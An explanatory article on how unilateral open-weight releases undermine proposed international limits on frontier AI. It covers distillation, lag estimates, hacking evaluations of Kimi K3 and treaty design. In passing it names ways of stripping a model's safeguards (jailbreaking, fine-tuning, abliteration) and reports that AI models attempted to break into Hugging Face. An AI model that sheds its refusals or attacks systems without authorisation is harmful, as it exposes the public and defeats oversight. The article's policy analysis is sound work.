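# Unilateral open release of frontier AI models and the weakest-link problem in international coordination

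## What open release is and how one release can undo a shared limit

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program processes an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, takes a great deal of computing power and money. Running the finished model takes far less, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it without the developer's help.

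Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Models released this way are called open-weight. The practice is common. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Open release becomes a problem for international coordination when a coalition of states or firms agrees on a limit to what its members will train, deploy or release. A holdout, meaning an actor that is able to exceed the limit and has not accepted it, can publish a model that exceeds it, and copies then circulate inside the members' own borders.

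### A download compared with an online service

Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so users receive answers but not the weights. Since every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can keep logs, screen for dangerous questions, close accounts, fix newly found weaknesses, or switch the model off. The developer can do none of this when someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own machine.

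"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Many developers publish weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as Özcan and colleagues point out. This hardly matters for a shared limit, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model. A licence gives the developer little control over how people use the weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

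A developer cannot recall a model once it has been released. It can delete its own copy and ask a hosting site to delete another, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks, and anyone who has one can make more. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a release spreads worldwide in minutes. Taking a model down may still be worthwhile because it makes the model harder for newcomers to find, but it does little about a determined person who already has the file.

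Monitoring also fails, because users can run the model on their own computer or rented hardware. Borders do little to slow the spread of the files. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models that people download from it come from Chinese companies, according to Loke and Casper (2026), in The Wire China. Because misuse is so hard to monitor after release, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models steers open-weight developers towards pre-release safeguards and clear documentation.

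Those safeguards are themselves fragile. A developer of a closed model has two layers of defence: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and separate filters that check what goes in and out. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the filters out. The refusals sit in the weights, and there are several ways to get rid of them:

- Jailbreaking leaves the weights alone and uses specially worded requests to get around the refusals.
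- Fine-tuning continues the training on a comparatively small set of examples in which the model complies.
- Abliteration locates the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it.

MacCarthy writes that removing a model's guardrails sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test is good evidence that the model no longer refused such requests, but poor evidence of its capability, since the answer may not have worked. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose may erode them without standard tests detecting it.

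MacCarthy objects that closed models have the same weakness, because customers can fine-tune some of them too. He is right that closed models are not immune, but a customer who fine-tunes one has to send the training examples to the developer, who can inspect them and cancel the job. He also argues that developers should not leave out safeguards just because users can remove them. This seems correct, but it does not solve the problem for a coalition.

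Modifying an open model can also make it more capable. Loke and Casper cite research in which people with limited computing budgets and varying expertise improved open models and adapted them for biological or cyber harm. A test of the model as released therefore gives a lower bound on the capabilities the public will soon have. An agreement that bases its limit on such tests should have evaluators test a modified copy as well.

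As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and they warned against treating that as evidence of safety. It is some evidence that the models available at the time were safe, but it is little evidence about later models with new abilities.

Open release has real benefits, and a limit that ignored them would lose support it needs. Businesses can adapt an open model to their own purposes without depending on a handful of suppliers. Researchers anywhere can inspect it. Loke and Casper count this as a rare advantage between rivals, because Chinese and American scientists can each check the other side's open models against a standard without having to trust anyone. The Chinese and American governments both treat open models as central to innovation. The economic case so far relies on analogy with open-source software. Özcan and colleagues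 cite an estimate that such software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies look specifically at open-weight AI.

### Distillation

A developer who cannot afford to build an ability from raw data can often copy it by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and discards answers that fail some check, such as code that does not run. It then trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts, adjusting the student's weights θ to reduce the sum of −log p_θ(answer | prompt) over all the remaining pairs, where p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. This is cheaper because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out how to produce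 good answers. The student must already be a competent model before this training, and it tends to do worse on topics that the prompts did not cover.

The teacher can be a closed model, since distillation needs only its answers. A coalition whose firms sell access to strong models is also selling training data to holdouts, unless those firms detect and block the long runs of requests that distillation requires. The student need not inherit the teacher's refusals, because its developer chooses which answers go into the training set. MacCarthy reports that in 2026 some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones.

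An open-weight teacher is even more useful than one reached through a service. The student's developer can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carries more information than the one word a service returns. The developer can also run the teacher as often as the hardware allows, and no provider can cut off access by closing an account. One release can therefore help many developers who had no part in it.

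### What a limit can cover, and what an outside release does to it

A holdout can bring about the situation that an agreement's members gave something up to avoid, though it breaches nothing because it never accepted the agreement. How far it succeeds depends on what the members limited.

A shared limit on release is the most vulnerable to a single open release. If members agree not to publish the weights of models above some level of capability and an outsider publishes such weights, the public has a model of that level despite the members' restraint. The members can still hold back stronger models.

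Under a limit on deployment, members agree not to offer certain models, or to offer them only with safeguards or to vetted customers. If someone outside the agreement releases such a model, anyone else can deploy it. Member states can still enforce the limit against ordinary businesses, such as a hospital or bank, that use the model openly. The limit does much less to restrain people who intend harm and hide what they run, though they are usually the reason for it.

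Limits on training are a more complicated case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes coordination with China and US legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The purpose is to slow progress at the frontier, so this kind of limit survives if a holdout publishes a model weaker than the best that members already have. Open models have in fact trailed closed ones by some months. If the published model exceeds the training ceiling, the holdout had already defeated the limit when it trained the model in private, and publication then spreads the result to everyone, including the members' own laboratories. Those laboratories could fine-tune the model or distil from it with far less computing power than the original training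 took, and a ceiling that counts only the computing power used in each training run would miss this.

### Who might release, and an example

Suppose ten countries agree that, from January, no company on their territory will offer or publish a model that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Six companies have such models nearly ready and shelve them. In June, a company in an eleventh country publishes the weights of such a model. Its government never joined the agreement, so it has broken no promise. Within days there are copies in all ten member countries, and someone has posted a version that refuses no requests. The members' hospitals now face the attacks the agreement was supposed to prevent. The six companies have lost half a year of sales and start asking their governments why they should keep holding back.

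Economists call a shared benefit a weakest-link good when its level depends on the smallest contribution anyone makes. If g₁ to g₁₁ stand for the restraint of the eleven countries, on a scale from 0 to 1, their shared protection is min(g₁, …, g₁₁). If ten countries are at 1 and one is at 0, the protection is 0, and no extra effort by the ten can raise it. A real release usually undoes less than in this extreme case, because large models need costly hardware and defenders have had the months before the release to prepare.

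The releaser in the example is a firm, which is the familiar case. One such firm is Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, the open-weight model at the centre of a dispute in 2026. Another is Meta, which planned in August 2026 to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2. Firms differ in what they consider safe, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. But a firm has a home government, and it has customers and assets to lose.

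A state that has not signed the agreement may order or allow a release for reasons that have little to do with any company's profits. According to Loke and Casper, Chinese policymakers see open-weight AI as a way to speed up industrial upgrading and reduce the effect of American controls on chip exports.

The remaining possibility is an anonymous or loosely organised group. It could post stolen or leaked weights, or a lawfully released model with the safeguards removed, without training a model of its own. A coalition might never learn whom to approach.

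### International commitments in December 2026

No binding global limit on advanced AI exists, so any account of how an outside release would undo one can only concern proposed limits. The existing commitments by governments and companies are much looser than these proposals.

US media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics scheduled for the US and Chinese presidents' summit in Beijing earlier in the year, though Loke and Casper caution that neither government confirmed it. In September the two sides announced a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides' official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe it in nearly identical terms, as an exchange of views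 on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage restricts what anyone may train or publish. Within days President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the US government, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

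In the United States, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading because, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. In his summary, none of the four concerns whether a company may publish a model's weights.

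The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer has signed it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

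The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November, does mention open weights. In it, developers recognise that people may strip out a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, and agree that it is important to tackle this without giving up what open models offer. Hugging Face and the French open-weight developer Mistral AI both signed, which gives the passage some credibility. But it sets no ceiling, and neither the United States nor China signed. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes every copy of a published model.

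The US government also runs a voluntary review of frontier models before release, under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The review's terms are confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish them. MacCarthy reports that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models, both Chinese and American, and attributes this partly to a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He wants Washington to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market, open or closed, and argues that exempting open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate.

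## Estimate how much of a limit one release undoes

The release in the ten-country example cut the members' protection from 1 to 0, but most real ones undo only part of a limit. The designer of an agreement can estimate how much by answering four questions:

1. What harm should the limit prevent? "Misuse of AI" is too vague to test. "Criminals without expert skills break into hospital networks" is specific enough.
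2. At what level of capability does that harm arise, and which test detects the level?
3. When could an outsider reach it? This depends mostly on the lag and on whether the outsider has enough chips.
4. What would the release add to what people can already get from older open models and from closed services?

Each harm should have its own estimate, because the same model can be excellent at breaking into computers but of little use to someone trying to make a virus.

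### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurements of the lag. Raschka took each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time, and counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with that score to the publication of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Most earlier flagships fall in between, with Kimi K3 at 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

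The lag also grows daily until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December even though the model had not changed. The lag on the day of release matters more to a coalition, because that is when the public gets the ability.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages over days instead of releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. "Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model passes if it beats the closed one in only 5 percent of resamplings of the scores. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts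 the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

These figures probably understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and neither Raschka nor Epoch can count those. A coalition that wants to limit training should care most about these unreleased models.

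The lag for a particular harm can differ from the general lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest general lag of any open model, but it is a poor guide to the lag in hacking because Moonshot reduced its hacking ability before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In mid-2026 the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. By October the gap was 6 to 7 months on Epoch's cybersecurity index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed model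 scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but six months seems a fair planning figure for hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, so a coalition worried about biology would need to measure that lag separately.

### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

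ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack in stages, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest closed models reached on an average of 20 flaws.

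The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a target and initial access.

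With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has a 65 percent chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The simulation has no active defenders, so real attackers would do worse against networks that have them. The security company Irregular reached a similar overall view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

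This release would have undone a fair part, but not all, of a limit meant to keep unskilled criminals out of small, neglected networks, since GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through the simulated network. It would have undone very little of a limit meant to stop new attacks on well-maintained software such as Chrome.

That estimate was soon out of date. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A coalition would have to repeat the estimate for every major open release.

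### How many months a freeze buys

Suppose a coalition freezes its models at a capability ceiling on 1 January, when the best open model belongs to an outsider and is six months behind. If the outsider keeps up its pace, it reaches the ceiling on 1 July, and on 1 September it publishes a model that is two months of progress above the ceiling.

Without the freeze, the members' closed models would have reached that level on 1 March and open models on 1 September. The freeze therefore delayed the first appearance of the ability anywhere by six months but did not delay public access.

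This is a poor result for a coalition mainly worried about misuse by the public. The limit may even have made matters worse, because without it defenders would have had a stronger closed model for six months and could have used it to find and fix flaws. A coalition mainly worried about the frontier itself, for instance because nobody knows how to control the next generation of models, still got the six-month delay it wanted.

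The answer changes if the outsider depended on distillation. It can still catch up with the ceiling at its old pace, because the members' existing models can serve as teachers, but above the ceiling it has no teacher. Let L be the lag in months, and let r be the outsider's pace above the ceiling as a fraction of its old pace. Take an ability that lies x months of normal progress above the ceiling. The outsider reaches it in month L + x/r. Without the freeze, closed models would have had it in month x and open models in month x + L. The freeze therefore delays its first appearance by L + x/r − x months and public access by x/r − x months. With a lag of six months and an ability six months above the ceiling, the results are:

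| Outsider's pace above the ceiling | Outsider reaches the ability | Delay in first appearance | Delay in public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Month 12 | 6 months | None |
| Half | Month 18 | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | Month 30 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Zero | Never | Indefinite | Indefinite |

The last column depends on how much the outsider slows down, not on the lag. The gain is also small just above the ceiling. At half pace, the model published in September would have come out in November.

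Nobody knows the value of r, and the evidence is mixed. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal to it. If he is right, they would slow down a lot without an advancing American frontier to distill from. The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the American models. But Lawfare quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance, and reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a similar view.

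Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and at working as an agent solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This does not rule out distillation, since the fine-tuning examples could have come from a stronger model. But a computer can check whether a program runs or an attack works, so a developer can train these skills by trial and error without a stronger model to learn from. A cautious designer would assume that the outsider's progress in hacking does not slow at all, and would hope for more delay in abilities that only an expert can grade.

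A limit like this has been partly tested once, when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) says that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believed nobody could keep such abilities in safe hands any longer. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold, though it scores slightly lower on Epoch's index, at 160 against 165. On either measure, one company's restraint kept the ability from the public for roughly five months or a little longer. The test was only partial because Anthropic's competitors kept improving their own models, so an outsider that relied on distillation still had new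 models to learn from.

### Why one release may do limited damage

Scott Alexander gives several reasons for calm in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He is neutral on open weights but doubts that they are sustainable in the long run. Others add, as a further reason for calm, that large models are expensive to run.

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD describes running the model on a server with eight of its high-end AI chips. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert roughly estimates that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day. That is far too expensive for a teenager, but an organised criminal group could afford it.

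Most attackers would not need to buy or rent whole machines, because hosting companies sell access to open models by the word. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested. Hosts can screen customers, so an attacker who wants privacy still has to find the hardware. But the cost of hardware mainly limits how many attacks someone can run at once, and does little to stop a person who needs a few dozen answers about a pathogen.

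Alexander also argues that people can use a published model but cannot improve on it. He had objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that would let anyone who had them become a frontier laboratory. He changed his mind because AI turned out to need enormous computing power. He is right about ordinary users and about the cost of training the next frontier model from scratch, but less right about competent developers, since Z.ai made progress by fine-tuning alone.

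He also argues that closed models are about six months ahead, so if they are aligned and an open one turns out to be dangerous, their developers have six months to warn everyone and prepare. This is a good argument under current conditions, but it assumes that the leading developers keep improving their models. Under a freeze, their lead shrinks every month and disappears when the outsider reaches the limit. To keep the benefit, a coalition would have to let vetted defenders use stronger models than everyone else, which is possible under a limit on deployment but not under a limit on training.

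Alexander thinks that governments will react strongly after people misuse AI to cause a first, small disaster, and that a ban is not worth spending political capital on before then. He expects hacking to cause some billions of dollars of damage, and governments to act long before the internet collapses. He expects bioterrorism to escalate gradually as well, and thinks an attack that kills two people instead of one would cause enough panic to bring in a ban. He says the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a huge one is possible. A ban after the first disaster would also leave the model that made it possible in circulation, because it would only stop new releases.

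So far, events have mostly supported Lambert on hacking. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he wrote that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people called Black October. On 30 October he still largely held that such a release accelerates existing trouble rather than creating a new kind, but he admitted he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

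Defenders' lead can also be shorter than it looks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. Users remain vulnerable until they install a fix, and attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

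### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Many technology companies go further and argue that openness makes people safer. They made the case on 24 July in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They concede that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models of comparable strength when attackers have advanced AI, and that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure and concentrates control of critical technology.

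Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models, and Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed ones. In his reply, Amodei denied wanting a ban and said that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

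His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as Covid vaccines showed. The letter doesn't address this, as its examples of defence come from software. Its argument has some support there. When OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face in July, the company used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder. The disagreement is about how long a defence takes once the attack is possible, which varies by harm.

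The estimate should count concentration of power separately. If a limit leaves the strongest models with a handful of companies, an outside release weakens their hold, and people who fear concentrated power will count that as a gain. That gain does not make a dangerous ability less dangerous, but the concentration is a real drawback of the limit.

Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because those threaten China as well. His preferred policy has the same weakness as a limit on release, because a developer who skips the tests can still publish. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese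 government has evidently not seen the releases so far as an unacceptable risk.

### Which harms a delay reduces

A published model stays available for good, but the danger from it lasts only until a defence is in place. If the release comes in month T and the defence is ready in month D, the public is exposed for D − T months, or not at all if the defence comes first. Three cases show how much this matters:

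- Software that updates itself. Defenders with early access to strong models find the flaws, and users get the fixes within, say, four months. A release in month 6 does little harm through those flaws, and delaying it further gains nothing.
- A pandemic virus. If a broad defence takes 36 months, a release in month 12 leaves 24 months of exposure. Delaying it by six months cuts this by a quarter, which is worth a lot when one attack could kill millions.
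- Equipment that nobody will ever update, such as old hospital devices. The defence never comes, so a delay postpones the danger but does not shorten it. The owner has to replace the equipment or take it off the network.

The calculation assumes that somebody uses the delay to prepare. If nobody fixes software or builds up vaccine capacity in those six months, the same harm happens later. An agreement could therefore require members to spend on defence as well as to hold back.

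Length of exposure is the wrong measure for harms that a single event can cause. Nobody can reverse a pandemic once it has spread, for example. Other developers also permanently keep whatever they have learned or distilled from a published model, even if its users later move on.

### Exit and relaxation clauses

The best open models are about six months behind the frontier, so if a ceiling is meant to last several years, someone outside the agreement will probably release a model above it within the first year or two. The agreement should specify in advance what happens then.

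Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such agreements might loosen or end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used in training, and that some less capable states stay outside. He compares several conditions for raising the cap or ending the agreement, including a fixed expiry date, a finding by experts that the world is better prepared, a period without AI incidents, and a right to withdraw after extraordinary events. He recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise the cap. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, but he would omit this right if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

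The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider that was well behind gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who give notice when building begins can resume in time to stay ahead. The period is much less suitable when the first sign of trouble is a published model, because members would stay bound for four months while everyone else used a stronger model than members are allowed to build.

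START, the American–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, allowed withdrawal with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests. There is also precedent for leaving a treaty because of threats from non-parties. The United States cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But a withdrawal can be disputed, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

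General treaty law is a weak substitute for a written clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as such a change. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and a coalition that had discussed outside releases could hardly claim they were unforeseen.

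Full withdrawal would also restart the race between members over a model that may exceed the ceiling by only a little. A better clause would raise the ceiling to the published model's level, and only for the abilities where that model exceeds it. A model that is better at hacking but no better at biology would then loosen only the limit on hacking. Evaluators would have to test each ability separately, again on a modified copy, since Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro show that a model's general score can fail to reflect its performance in one field. Vetted defenders should get access to the members' strongest models without a notice period.

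Such a clause would encourage abuse. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to satisfy any relaxation condition, whatever its purpose. A company in a member country that wanted a higher ceiling could secretly help an outsider publish a model. The clause should therefore not apply if a member's government or one of its companies supplied the money, chips or model for the release.

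If outsiders keep publishing, the ceiling will keep rising with their releases. In the timeline with a six-month lag and an outsider that does not slow down, members would always be six months behind where the frontier would otherwise have been. That is much less delay than a fixed ceiling is meant to provide, but six months more than there would be if the first release ended the agreement and members' laboratories had never stopped preparing to resume.

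## Work out who gains from releasing while others hold back

The weakest-link formula shows how much protection remains after a release. To find out whether anyone would want to release, a designer also has to compare what each actor gets from holding back with what it gets from publishing.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells the story that the economist Jack Hirshleifer used in 1983 to present weakest-link goods. The people of a low-lying island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke, so everyone is only as protected as that dyke allows. Hirshleifer contrasted this with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. If several countries look for a vaccine, for example, everyone can use the best one. A coalition against dangerous releases needs both kinds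 of good, because restraint is weakest-link and some defensive work is best-shot.

With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else to provide it. Waiting does not work with the dykes, because an islander who builds a low one floods his own land too. Brooks gives a textbook version with two players. Each player gives up 1 to contribute and gets 2 back if both contribute, for a net gain of 1. A player who drops out gets 0, so neither wants to drop out. But if neither contributes, a player who starts alone loses 1. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

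### An example with three actors

Suppose three actors can each release a dangerous model. Each gains 10 if all of them hold back and 0 if anyone releases, and each actor that holds back loses 3, for instance in sales. If all hold back, each ends up with 7. An actor that releases instead ends up with 0, so universal restraint is stable. Universal release is also stable, because an actor that holds back alone loses 3 and gains nothing.

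Trust determines which of the two happens. If an actor thinks each of the two others will independently hold back with probability p, restraint is worth it when 10p² is more than 3, so p must be above about 55 percent. With ten other actors, p must be above about 89 percent. A large group therefore needs much more confidence in each member, even though nobody in it gains from a release.

Now give A a private gain of 12 from releasing, such as new customers or national prestige.

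| What happens | A gets | B and C each get |
|---|---|---|
| All restrain | 7 | 7 |
| A releases without a private gain | 0 | −3 |
| A releases with a private gain of 12 | 12 | −3 |
| A releases with that gain, and B and C stop restraining | 12 | 0 |
| A releases with that gain and pays a penalty of 6 | 6 | −3 |

A now gets 12 from releasing and 7 from holding back, so it releases. B and C's restraint then burdens them without protecting anyone, so they stop holding back too. More trust would not help, because A releases even when it is certain that the others will hold back. A penalty of more than 5 for releasing would change A's choice, as would a payment of more than 5 that A receives only if it holds back. B and C each gain 7 from A's restraint, so together they could afford the payment, although each would rather the other paid.

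So "weakest link" describes how contributions combine into a shared benefit, but it doesn't determine each party's incentives. The formula for the benefit is the same whether A's private gain is 0 or 12, but the agreement holds at 0 and collapses at 12.

Brooks also objects that an islander can build a dyke around his own land. On a square island with two owners, this means building along three side-lengths instead of two, which costs more but protects him even if his neighbour's dyke is low. In AI, a country might secure its own hospitals and power grid in case someone publishes a strong hacking model. This limits the damage, but it can also make the country more willing to release a model itself. If A's own defences leave it with 4 after a release, it gives up only 3 by releasing, so a private gain of 4 is enough to make releasing worthwhile.

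The example also treats A as a single actor that bears the whole loss, but a company usually bears only part of it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a laboratory's payoff as π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm to society and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears itself. The laboratory gains from releasing if the extra profit exceeds χ times the extra harm. If a release does $1 billion of extra harm and the company bears 1 percent of it, the company gains if the release brings in more than $10 million in extra profit. Its home government might bear far more of the harm and want to stop the release. A designer should therefore calculate the gain or loss separately for the company and for the state.

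### Actors who want the model to be public

An actor may also release a model without profiting from it, because it thinks the release makes the world better off. Weitzman (2015) studied a similar problem in climate policy in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet quickly. He puts the cost at very roughly $8 billion a year, so one determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Countries want different amounts of cooling, and if the others cannot undo it, the country that wants the most sets the level for everyone.

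Weitzman calls this country the free driver, in contrast to a free rider, who benefits from what others provide. If x₁ to xₙ are the levels that the n countries want, the level they all get is max(x₁, …, xₙ). This is equivalent to the weakest-link formula, in which the least restraint sets the outcome for everyone, because the least restrained actor publishes the most capable model.

Suppose five countries of equal size want the best public model to have a capability of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 on some scale. Without an agreement they all get 10, which only the fifth country wants. Weitzman assumes that each country's loss is proportional to its distance from the level it wants, and he suggests weighting an excess three times as heavily as a shortfall. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the total loss is 19.5 at level 10 and falls to its minimum of 3.25 at level 3.

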